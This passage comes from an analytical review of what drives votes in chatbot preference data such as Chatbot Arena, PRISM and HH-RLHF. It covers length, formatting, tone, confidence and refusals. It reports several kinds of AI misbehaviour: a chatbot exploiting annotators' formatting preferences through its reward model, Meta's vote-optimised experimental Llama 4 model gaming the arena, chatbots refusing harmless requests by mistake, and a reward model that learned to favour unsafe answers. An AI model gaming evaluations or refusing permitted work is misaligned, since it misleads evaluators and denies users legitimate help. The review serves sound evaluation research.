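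Length came first in this dataset even though its models were told to stay within 50 words. This fits the French result that length matters most among short answers. Chen and colleagues also use the logarithm of the word count, which treats going from 30 to 60 words the same as going from 60 to 120. Like the ratio that LMSYS uses, it measures proportional differences in length.

The identity of the model that wrote an answer predicted its rating better than all twelve features did. Model and position alone explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding the features raised this to 25.6 per cent. The researchers had looked at the overall association between length and ratings before they wrote their analysis plan, so their finding about length was not a new discovery.

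### Formatting as a single feature

Movva and colleagues found much larger effects of formatting. In their Chatbot Arena data, a single component covers headings, lists and bold type. At equal length, answers with more of this formatting were predicted to win about 59.5 per cent of the time, 19 percentage points more often than their opponents.

This formatting difference occurs in 45 per cent of pairs, so by the same rough conversion used for refusals, a 19-point change corresponds to a weight of about 0.26 per standard deviation. That is about the same as the weight LMSYS found for length, and more than three times its combined weights for lists, headings and bold type.

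Part of the gap probably arises because Movva and colleagues did not include a column for each chatbot. In the French votes, leaving out these columns more than doubled the weight on bold type. Movva and colleagues also removed questions about mathematics and coding, where voters may care less about layout than about a working solution. They measured formatting from embeddings, which can also pick up other qualities of a well-organised answer.

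The preference was even stronger in the Community Alignment dataset. Answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a predicted win rate of about 26 per cent, 48 points below that of their opponents. One model wrote all the answers, so differences in strength between models cannot explain the result.

Differences in content could still explain some of the 48-point preference for bullet points over paragraphs. The annotators also preferred answers with practical steps to answers that advised a change of mindset, by 17 points, and steps are easy to write as bullet points. Movva and colleagues estimated the two preferences separately, so their estimate for bullet points may include some of the preference for steps. They also estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs.

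### Does style control produce a better ranking?

Whether style control removes a bias or a sign of quality matters in practice, because it can move well-known models a long way:

| Ranking | Adjusted for | Models that fell | Models that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 (LMSYS) | Length and formatting | Grok-2-mini, 6 to 18; GPT-4o-mini, 6 to 11 | Claude 3 Opus, 16 to 10; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6 to 4 |
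| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 (Scale AI) | Length, formatting and loading time | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 to 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5 to 8 | Claude Opus 4, 6 to 3; GPT-5 Chat, 2 to 1 |
| Compar:IA research data (Zilinskas and colleagues) | Formatting | Mistral Small 2603, 9 to 33; Mistral Large 2512, 3 to 24 | GPT-5.3, 45 to 27 |
| Compar:IA website, July 2026 (Zilinskas and colleagues) | Length and formatting | Mistral Medium 2508, 2 to 28 | GPT-5.3, 47 to 1 |

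Adjusting for formatting leaves most of the model ranking unchanged. In the French research data, the ratings before and after the adjustment have a correlation of 0.985, and they predict different winners in only 5.3 per cent of votes. But many models have nearly the same rating, so a small change in rating can mean a large change in rank. Adjusting for length and language as well as formatting moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

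When a ranking is adjusted for length or formatting, how far a model moves depends on the style of its answers as well as on how strongly each feature predicts votes. On Chatbot Arena, adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it to 8th. Length was by far the better predictor of votes overall, but plain formatting seems to have lowered this model's rank more than length did.

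On Scale AI's arena, o3 and o4-mini did not consistently return Markdown, and the company showed users their output unchanged. Both models tended to rank low. Adjusting for formatting alone lifted o3 from 9th to 5th, so it seems to have lost votes more because of its presentation than its content. With all three adjustments, however, o3 was back in 9th place.

Some of the new positions look more plausible than the old ones. Many people would expect GPT-5.3 to rank above 47th, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from other evaluations and prior beliefs, so it is not independent evidence. The adjusted ranking also has oddities, such as still placing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

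They therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. If style control removes a bias without removing the effect of capability, the adjusted ranking should agree with these benchmarks better than the raw one. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

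| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
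| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered agreement on all seven benchmarks, but every confidence interval for the change includes zero. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the change is −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven results are also not independent, because many models appear in several rows. The comparison does not support the idea that style control reveals capability, but it is too imprecise to show that style control does harm.

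The test also excludes GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest on the live site, since neither is matched with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even a perfect match would not fully answer the question, because tests of mathematics and coding do not measure how easy an answer is to read.

We would expect a slight fall in agreement if capable models tend to format more. In the French data, a model's average use of bold type, lists and headings has a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. This does not settle the matter either, because the ratings come from the same votes. Models that format heavily might be better, or they might have high ratings because voters like formatting.

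### Two answers from the same model

Comparing two answers from the same model holds the model's ability fixed. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants continued with one model and rated two different answers from it at each step. Chen and colleagues used the feature weights from the opening turns to predict which of the two answers people would prefer. Their predictions were correct for 54.8 per cent of 17,908 pairs, with a standard error of 0.4 points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

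Longer answers still got higher ratings in these same-model pairs, but the weight on length was 1.84 points, compared with 5.56 in the regression on opening turns. That regression adjusted for average differences between models, but not for cases where a model both writes more and does better on particular prompts. The weight may be smaller because same-model pairs remove this problem, but it may also be smaller because these ratings come later in a conversation.

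Even here, the longer answer may have contained something useful that the shorter one left out. Participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative and covered more viewpoints. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the longer answers had these qualities or only gave that impression.

### The same words with different formatting

To test whether formatting itself sways an evaluator, Zhang and colleagues compared answers that differed only in format. They had seven small chatbots answer prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each of several formats, they picked 200 answers that contained it and paired each with a copy that had the format removed. An evaluator unaffected by formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time.

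GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the version with a list in about 76 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tested six open-source models that predict preferences. Five of them chose the bold version between 77.5 and 99.25 per cent of the time, and the sixth chose it 37.5 per cent of the time. The six models chose the version with a list between 50 and 93.5 per cent of the time. Formatting alone changes the choices of many model evaluators, though by very different amounts.

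No person judged these pairs. Zhang and colleagues also describe human evaluators as strongly biased towards formats, but their evidence for this is observational. In the Chatbot Arena votes they examined, 7.6 per cent of winning answers contained bold type, compared with 4.5 per cent of losing ones, and 39 per cent of winning answers contained a list, compared with 32 per cent of losing ones. The winners and losers also differed in content, and the comparison does not adjust for which chatbot wrote them, so it is weaker evidence about people than the regressions on arena votes.

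Experiments on how formatting affects people have studied learning, not voting. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on cues such as headings and typographic emphasis in teaching materials. On average, these cues helped people remember and apply what they read, and reduced the mental effort they reported. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a voter who prefers the version with headings may be choosing the more useful answer, even when both versions contain the same words.

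In either case, a chatbot can pick up the preference during training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference data, compares the style of chatbots trained with different reward models. The chatbot whose reward model had learned from English-language votes used far more headings, bold type and lists than before, and wrote longer answers. The paper suggests that the chatbot was exploiting annotators' preferences that the reward model had learned.

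Zhang and colleagues found that a small amount of data can teach a reward model to prefer bold type. After they removed every example with bold type or lists from the training data, the model chose the bold version in 57.5 per cent of test pairs. When they added examples that favored bold type, making up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 88 per cent.

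## How much do tone, wording and expressed certainty count?

On Chatbot Arena, tone has a much smaller weight than length. In the French votes, varied vocabulary has a larger weight than length or bold type. Sounding certain tends to help an answer when it gives advice and hurt it when it gives an opinion on a controversial topic.

### Sentiment control on Chatbot Arena

By early 2025, newer chatbots seemed more emotionally expressive, and the operators of Chatbot Arena wanted to know whether this improved the chatbots' rankings. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the site's style control and called the result sentiment control.

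They counted the emoji in each chatbot's answers. To measure tone, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the whole conversation and choose one of five levels, from very negative to very positive. They told it to judge only the chatbot's manner and to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" included anger, sarcasm and strong dismissiveness.

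| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight with only emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 (+26.9%) | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 (+2.9%) | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 (+2.0%) | – |
| Bold type | 0.0135 (+1.4%) | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 (+2.9%) | 0.0419 (+4.3%) |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 (+1.5%) | 0.0262 (+2.7%) |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 (−2.5%) | −0.0463 (−4.5%) |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 (−4.2%) | −0.0516 (−5.0%) |
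| Very negative tone | −0.0034 (−0.3%) | 0.0008 (+0.1%) |
| Emoji | −0.0039 (−0.4%) | −0.0048 (−0.5%) |

The percentages are the weights converted to changes in win odds. The weights on both positive tones were larger when the regression left out length and formatting, so part of the apparent advantage of a warm tone overlaps with those features. The researchers gave no margins of error.

Each tone weight means little except in comparison with the others, because every answer has exactly one tone and can only be less neutral by being more positive or more negative. And if Chen, Chiang and colleagues standardized the differences in tone, as style control normally does, a rare tone could have a small weight even if it mattered a lot whenever it occurred.

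Tone looks much more important in the raw results. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. But these win rates do not adjust for length, formatting or which chatbot wrote the answer, so very positive answers may have won partly because stronger chatbots wrote them.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time and negative ones 65 per cent of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this is because some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me".

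Another possible reason is that some voters were judging correctness rather than tone, as the sample answers that LMArena published suggest. In the very negative sample, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot rudely but correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the negative sample, the chatbot complains about an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Two samples are too few to show how common such differences in correctness are.

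Chen, Chiang and colleagues also warn that positive answers may just be better answers. When they adjusted the ranking for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Length has by far the largest weight, so these changes may have little to do with tone.

### Emoji

Emoji have almost no association with winning votes on Chatbot Arena, but a small positive one in the French votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more emoji went with 8.8 per cent higher odds of winning in the French votes when emoji were the only feature considered. The increase was 3.5 per cent (1.5 to 5.4) when they included the other formatting features, and 3.3 per cent when they also added length and language.

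The two results may be compatible. Emoji help make an answer sound cheerful, so on Chatbot Arena the tone levels may account for some of the association between emoji and winning. The French regression has no measure of tone, so its weight on emoji may partly reflect a preference for warmth.

The weight on emoji also seems to depend on the task. It was 13.1 per cent for requests for lists or tables and 11.5 per cent for writing tasks, but close to zero for explanations, code and advice. The researchers sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, so this breakdown is exploratory.

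### Vocabulary variety

The share of different words in a text, known as the type-token ratio, falls as the text gets longer, so Zilinskas and colleagues also used a moving average. They calculated the ratio for the first 50 words of an answer, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averaged the results.

The sentence "The cat saw the dog and the dog ran" has five windows of five words. The first, "the cat saw the dog", has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The ratios for the other four are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, so the moving average is 0.8. The ordinary ratio for the whole sentence is 0.67 (six different words out of nine).

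A longer answer has more windows, but each is still 50 words long, so length alone does not lower the average. In the French data, the moving average has a correlation of only 0.05 with length. Within each of four groups of answers sorted by length, the correlation is between −0.04 and 0.11.

An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8 per cent higher odds of winning (14.9 to 18.9), a larger association than bold type or length had in the same regression. The estimate was 16.0 per cent in votes where the platform had paired the chatbots at random. Without a column for each chatbot, it was 32.3 per cent, so about half of the raw association comes from differences between chatbots.

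Variety predicted votes better among long answers. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.5 per cent higher odds of winning a vote among answers of above-median length, and 4.5 per cent higher odds among shorter ones. Length predicted votes better among the shorter answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on how they measured variety:

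| Measure | Change in win odds |
|---|---|
| Moving average | +16.8% |
| MTLD, another measure of variety designed to depend less on length | +12.7% |
| Moving average without function words such as "le" and "de" | +11.7% |
| Moving average without capitalised words, to exclude most names | +13.3% |

The association appears in every version, but its size is less certain. The main regression also includes the ordinary type-token ratio, which has a weight of −26.3 per cent. The two measures overlap, so the 16.8 per cent figure might be different without the ordinary ratio.

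It is also unclear what voters are responding to. An answer about headaches that mentions dehydration, caffeine and ibuprofen will usually have a more varied vocabulary than one that keeps recommending rest, but voters may prefer the first answer because it is more specific. Removing capitalised words does not rule this out, because most technical terms are not capitalised. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore avoid describing the measure as vocabulary "richness". Voters might also dislike repetition, which also lowers the moving average.

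Other measures of wording mattered less. Two of the three readability scores had no significant association with winning, and the third had a weight of 3.4 per cent. Answers with a larger share of long sentences had 3.6 per cent lower odds of winning. Two of the readability formulas were designed for English, so they may not work well on French.

### Confident statements on Chatbot Arena

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured expressed confidence directly. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two answers in each of 10,000 English Chatbot Arena conversations from June to August 2024 on 40 traits. For each trait, the model could choose one answer, both or neither.

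They summarize the results with a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (p − 0.5)/0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge chose one answer as showing the trait more, and p is the share of those pairs in which voters preferred that answer. Suppose one answer sounds more confident than the other in half of all pairs, and voters prefer it in 60 per cent of those pairs. Then κ is 0.2 and strength is 0.10, which means the more confident answer wins in 30 per cent of all pairs and loses in 20 per cent, a gap of 10 percentage points.

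The actual strength for confident statements was also 0.10 (0.08 to 0.11), compared with 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity. The strength was −0.05 for answers that admitted limitations or uncertainty and −0.07 for those with an avoidant tone. These figures are not adjusted for length or for the chatbot that wrote the answer. The judge also tended to label the same answers as confident, verbose and well structured, so some of the association with confidence may be due to length or formatting.

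Confidence is also hard to label. Two of the researchers independently compared 101 pairs of answers. When both thought the answers differed in confidence, they agreed on which was more confident only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for verbosity.

Measured confidence also depends on which LLM is the judge. In a separate comparison of chatbots from different companies, Findeis and colleagues switched the judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Haiku 4.5, and the measured difference in confidence between Google's and OpenAI's models changed by 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. With labels this unreliable, a strength of 0.10 is only weak evidence about how much voters value confidence.

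### Certainty about facts and about opinions

Movva and colleagues found several components related to certainty:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 points | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
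| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 points | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point | 12% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 points | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 points | 22% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 points | 10% |

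The prompts explain part of the contrast. Many HH-RLHF workers were asking for help with a task, and an assistant that expresses confusion does not provide it. When Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis with another embedding model, the closest component corresponded to answers that deflect the question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". These answers may lose because they contain so little information. The result does not show that people would reject a useful answer that also indicated how certain its claims were.

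The Reddit prompts are often requests for advice, where a definitive answer gives the reader something to act on. PRISM encouraged people to talk about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a definitive answer often takes a side and may annoy people who disagree. PRISM participants still disliked answers that expressed uncertainty instead of engaging with the question or that declined to give any opinion. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted chatbots to engage with controversial subjects but present more than one view.

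This could also explain an apparent conflict with Feedback Forensics, where Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM participants, like Chatbot Arena voters, favored confident statements. A chatbot can confidently explain what each side in the abortion debate believes without saying which side is right. The conflict might also arise because the two studies label answers differently and adjust for different things.

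The component descriptions are too rough to show how much tone counts. PRISM has two more components that Movva and colleagues describe as neutral in tone and free of personal opinions. One has a win-rate change of +5 points and the other −8. Since the descriptions are almost the same, the difference must come from something they leave out.

The −21-point estimate from Chatbot Arena does not adjust for refusals, which often come with disclaimers, so some of the apparent penalty for caution may be a penalty for not helping.

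Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to penalize all uncertainty, even though the raters wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible. They point to earlier research in which training on this dataset made models more overconfident. The reward model might then favor a confident answer even when it is wrong.

Preferences for formality also vary. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM participants favored more polite and less casual language than Chatbot Arena voters did. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers, formal language had a strength of 0.10 to 0.13 among the human raters.

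### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, Chatbot Arena was testing a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Users noticed that the two behaved differently and began to ask questions.

The site's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 votes involving the experimental version. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models. They also changed their policies and added the public version to the site. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta described the experimental model as optimized for chat, and the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models.

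The public version ranked 32nd on 12 April, well behind the leaders, though score differences between models are often marginal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers with those of the experimental version. Here a strength near 1 means the experimental version showed the trait more in almost every pair, and a negative strength means the public version tended to show it more.

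| Trait | Strength for the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The experimental version was clearly chattier, but the comparison does not show which of these traits won votes. Almost every answer combined them, so even thousands of votes could not separate the effect of enthusiasm from that of length. The weights from sentiment control suggest that length mattered more, but they describe differences of typical size, and these two versions differed far more than that. Some of the traits may also have been side effects of Meta's training that did not help win votes.

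## Do voters punish refusals?

Refusing hurts an answer's chances on Chatbot Arena more than any other feature Movva and colleagues found there. When two answers are equally long, one that refuses has a predicted win rate 31 percentage points below its opponent's. The preference is reversed in HH-RLHF for violent and illegal requests, where answers that engage have a predicted win rate 14 points below their opponents'. The difference probably comes more from what the two groups of raters had to judge than from their tastes.

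The word "refusal" covers several kinds of answer. In an ethical refusal, the chatbot declines because the request seems harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the ability or the information, such as the current price of gold. A chatbot may also discuss a topic such as abortion or religion but decline to give an opinion. And it may refuse a harmless request by mistake. Mistaken refusals usually read like any other ethical refusal, so spotting them means judging the request as well as the answer.

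### Ethical and technical refusals on Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, compared ethical and technical refusals in 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes on single-prompt conversations. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a small language model, which labelled the rest. The model matched the hand labels on 88 per cent of the answers held back for testing. The labels separate refusals from answers that attempt the task but include a disclaimer about a concern or limitation.

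| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of votes against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13 per cent. Voters were much more tolerant of ethical disclaimers, which give a warning and then attempt the task. These won 27 per cent.

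Pasch also ran a regression that adjusts for both models, the length of both answers, how closely each answer matches the prompt, and whether the other answer was itself a refusal or disclaimer. Ethical refusals were 37 percentage points less likely to win than ordinary answers, and technical refusals were 21 points less likely. The 37-point penalty is larger than the 36 per cent of votes that ordinary answers win, which is possible because a linear regression does not keep probabilities between 0 and 1. The exact size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly larger for ethical refusals than for technical ones.

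One possible reason voters punish ethical refusals more than technical ones is that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment of the user, while a chatbot that refuses for technical reasons is only admitting a limitation. Another is that technical refusals may compete against weaker answers. If one chatbot cannot look up the price of gold, its opponent often cannot either, and may have to guess. The votes do not show which explanation is right.

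The penalty in these data looks much larger than the one Movva and colleagues found. In their results, refusals win about 34.5 per cent of votes, excluding ties. Their refusal component is active in 16 per cent of pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 per cent. The component probably also captures milder differences, such as an answer that does only part of the task, which would reduce the average penalty.

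### How the chatbot words its refusal

Voters punish some refusals less than others. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher, and those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference. Pasch concludes that chatbots should avoid stock phrases, explain why they are refusing and offer alternatives. But offering a useful alternative also makes a refusal longer, so the result for length doesn't show that voters reward an explanation on its own.

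*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment, provides better evidence on explanations. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still more satisfied with hallucinated (made-up) answers than with refusals. This is a problem particularly for technical refusals, because a chatbot is often right to admit ignorance.

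### Datasets where refusals win

The estimates of Movva and colleagues differ sharply between datasets:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
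| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for refusing comes from the red-teaming instructions, which had workers pick the more harmful answer, which then counted as the loser. If one answer explained how to commit a burglary and the other refused, a worker following the instructions would have made the refusal the winner, whichever answer they would have wanted as a user. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for training models to be safe, shows an even stronger preference for refusing harmful requests.

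Voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own requests, and nobody asks them to consider whether a request could hurt someone. If one chatbot writes the erotic story a visitor asked for and the other declines, the visitor has little reason to vote for the one that declined. Someone who had not made the request might vote differently.

The preference for refusals in HH-RLHF is specific to harmful requests, which are also the subject of the red-teaming instructions. In general, answers that offered apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of addressing the prompt had a win-rate change of −3 points. The datasets also contain different requests and models, so a clean test of the instructions would have people judge the same pairs twice, once as users and once as judges of harm.

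Voters on Chatbot Arena may also like some of the content that chatbots refuse to write. The 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content remained when Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals, and when they removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused. But another component, for answers that produce explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, is associated with a win rate only 1 point higher. Since the component names are only rough descriptions, these results don't establish how strongly voters prefer sexual content.

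### Declining to give an opinion

Movva and colleagues found that in PRISM, answers directly addressing a prompt about abortion gained 11 points, and answers lacking substantive information about Israel and Palestine lost 18. Answers that declined to give a personal opinion lost 14 points. On Chatbot Arena, answers in which the chatbot explained that it was an AI without personal experiences or opinions lost only 3 points.

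The PRISM figures probably look large partly because they compare only top-rated answers with bottom-rated ones. The same is true of the 44-point advantage of informative answers, which also combines the effect of not refusing with the effect of saying more than a few words.

Chen and colleagues used the ratings of all the answers instead. They counted phrases such as "as an AI", "I cannot provide" and "I do not have personal opinions", and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this language was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower on the 100-point slider. Phrases that only urged caution, such as advice to consult a professional, had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points). Participants seem to have minded refusals more than warnings.

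The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. Participants may have thought it more reasonable for a chatbot to hold back there. Or the phrases may have meant something different, since counting phrases doesn't distinguish "I cannot provide that", which usually ends the answer, from "As an AI, I have no personal opinions", which can open a full account of both sides of a debate.

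This may also explain why the two analyses of PRISM seem to disagree about controversial topics. Even the components in PRISM are hard to reconcile, since avoiding moral and political judgments and controversial topics goes with a gain of 8 points, while declining to give an opinion goes with a loss of 14. The data suggest that participants preferred answers with substance, but they don't show whether participants wanted the chatbot to take a side.

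### Does the refusal itself put people off?

Both answers in a pairwise vote respond to the same prompt, so an offensive or difficult prompt cannot by itself explain why the refusal loses. But chatbots that refuse often may also be worse in other ways. Pairs of answers from the same model in PRISM partly control for this, and refusal language was still associated with lower ratings in those pairs, though the penalty fell to 0.81 points.

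Stronger causal evidence comes from a study that did not use votes. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and fulfil a nearly identical one later. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment in two large chatbot conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He compared conversations with similar opening prompts and similar scores from a risky-content filter, and checked whether users sent another message after the first answer.

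The estimates were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The method assumes that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A phrase users added to get around the chatbot's restrictions could break this assumption if those measures missed it.

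Sending another message is also a different outcome from a vote. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kireyev estimated that refusals raised the chance of continuing by 8 points, though the margin of error included zero. He attributes this to persistent users who retried the request. Those users would probably have voted against the refusal. The study makes it more plausible that refusals cause dissatisfaction, but it doesn't show how many votes models lose by refusing, or whether users are annoyed by the refusal itself or by not getting a useful answer.

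### Which refusals deserve to lose?

A vote against a refusal doesn't show whether the chatbot should have refused. Voters are right to prefer a chatbot that tells a joke over one that refuses because it mistakes the joke for an insult, but they reward harm if they prefer one that helps someone hurt a child. Researchers therefore need a separate way to decide which requests a chatbot ought to refuse.

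Pasch checked the prompts that led to ethical refusals with OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter that flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It flagged only 30 per cent of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably mistakes, but the filter can miss harmful requests, so 70 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share that were mistaken.

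Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of votes and lost 43 per cent on prompts the filter had flagged, and won 7 per cent and lost 55 per cent on the rest. Excluding ties, they won about 20 per cent of votes on flagged prompts and 11 per cent on the others. Voters may therefore be somewhat more forgiving when a refusal is justified.

The difference could also come from the answer the refusal was compared with. Ties were more common on flagged prompts (45 per cent, compared with 38), perhaps because both chatbots refused more often. A refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer that does the task, and these win rates do not adjust for that. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

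The breakdown by subject is less reliable. Refusals won 15 per cent of votes on prompts about illegal activity and 5 per cent on violent prompts. But Pasch reports identical win, loss and tie rates for violent and sexual prompts, which would be a surprising coincidence, so the figures may contain an error.

People's views of a refusal may depend little on whether the user meant harm. In a controlled study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged how ethically appropriate chatbot responses were. The way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and the user's intent for 0.04 per cent. If arena voters judge refusals the same way, their votes will be a poor guide to which refusals were justified.

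A refusal can also be the better answer when the chatbot can't do the task. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that claiming to be able to generate images, rather than admitting to being unable to, was associated with a win rate 3 points lower. This suggests that voters do not always punish a chatbot for admitting a limitation, at least when the limitation is easy to see.

### Reversing votes against refusals

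Movva and colleagues found that the pairs in which their refusal component was strongest mainly contained correct refusals of toxic requests, and that the other answer often contained unsafe content. The high share of unflagged prompts, by contrast, might suggest that most votes against ethical refusals are harmless. Both findings can be true, because the strongest examples need not resemble the typical refusal.

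They then tested how these votes affect a reward model. They trained one model on the original Chatbot Arena votes and others on copies in which they had reversed up to 1,000 votes so that the refusal won, starting with the pairs where the refusal component was strongest.

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The model trained on the original votes scored only 8.9 per cent, which means it had learned to favor unsafe answers. Training with 1,000 of those votes reversed raised the score to 46.2 per cent, while accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

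Because this experiment changed the training data, it shows that the votes themselves caused much of the reward model's poor performance on safety, but not that every reversed vote was wrong. One of the published examples is a request for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten her fellow passengers. Many readers would consider that acceptable dark fiction and agree with the voter who preferred the chatbot that wrote it. Reversing many more votes would probably include more cases like this one, and eventually teach the reward model to favor refusing harmless requests.

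Reversing the same 1,000 votes also changed the ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro by gaining 112 points, which nearly doubles a model's odds of winning. Claude's gain is surprisingly large, given that the votes came from two public releases that together held about 240,000 conversations before filtering.

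The newer models that ranked highest tended to lose the most points, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that these models refuse less often. Some of the shift comes from reversing votes, which turns the refusing model's loss into a win. Leaving those votes out would have moved the ratings less, and the researchers would not have had to assume that the refusal was the better answer.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled how arena users choose prompts and preferred answers. They found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more requests, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete on risky prompts. A single score per model therefore combines answer quality with refusal policy.

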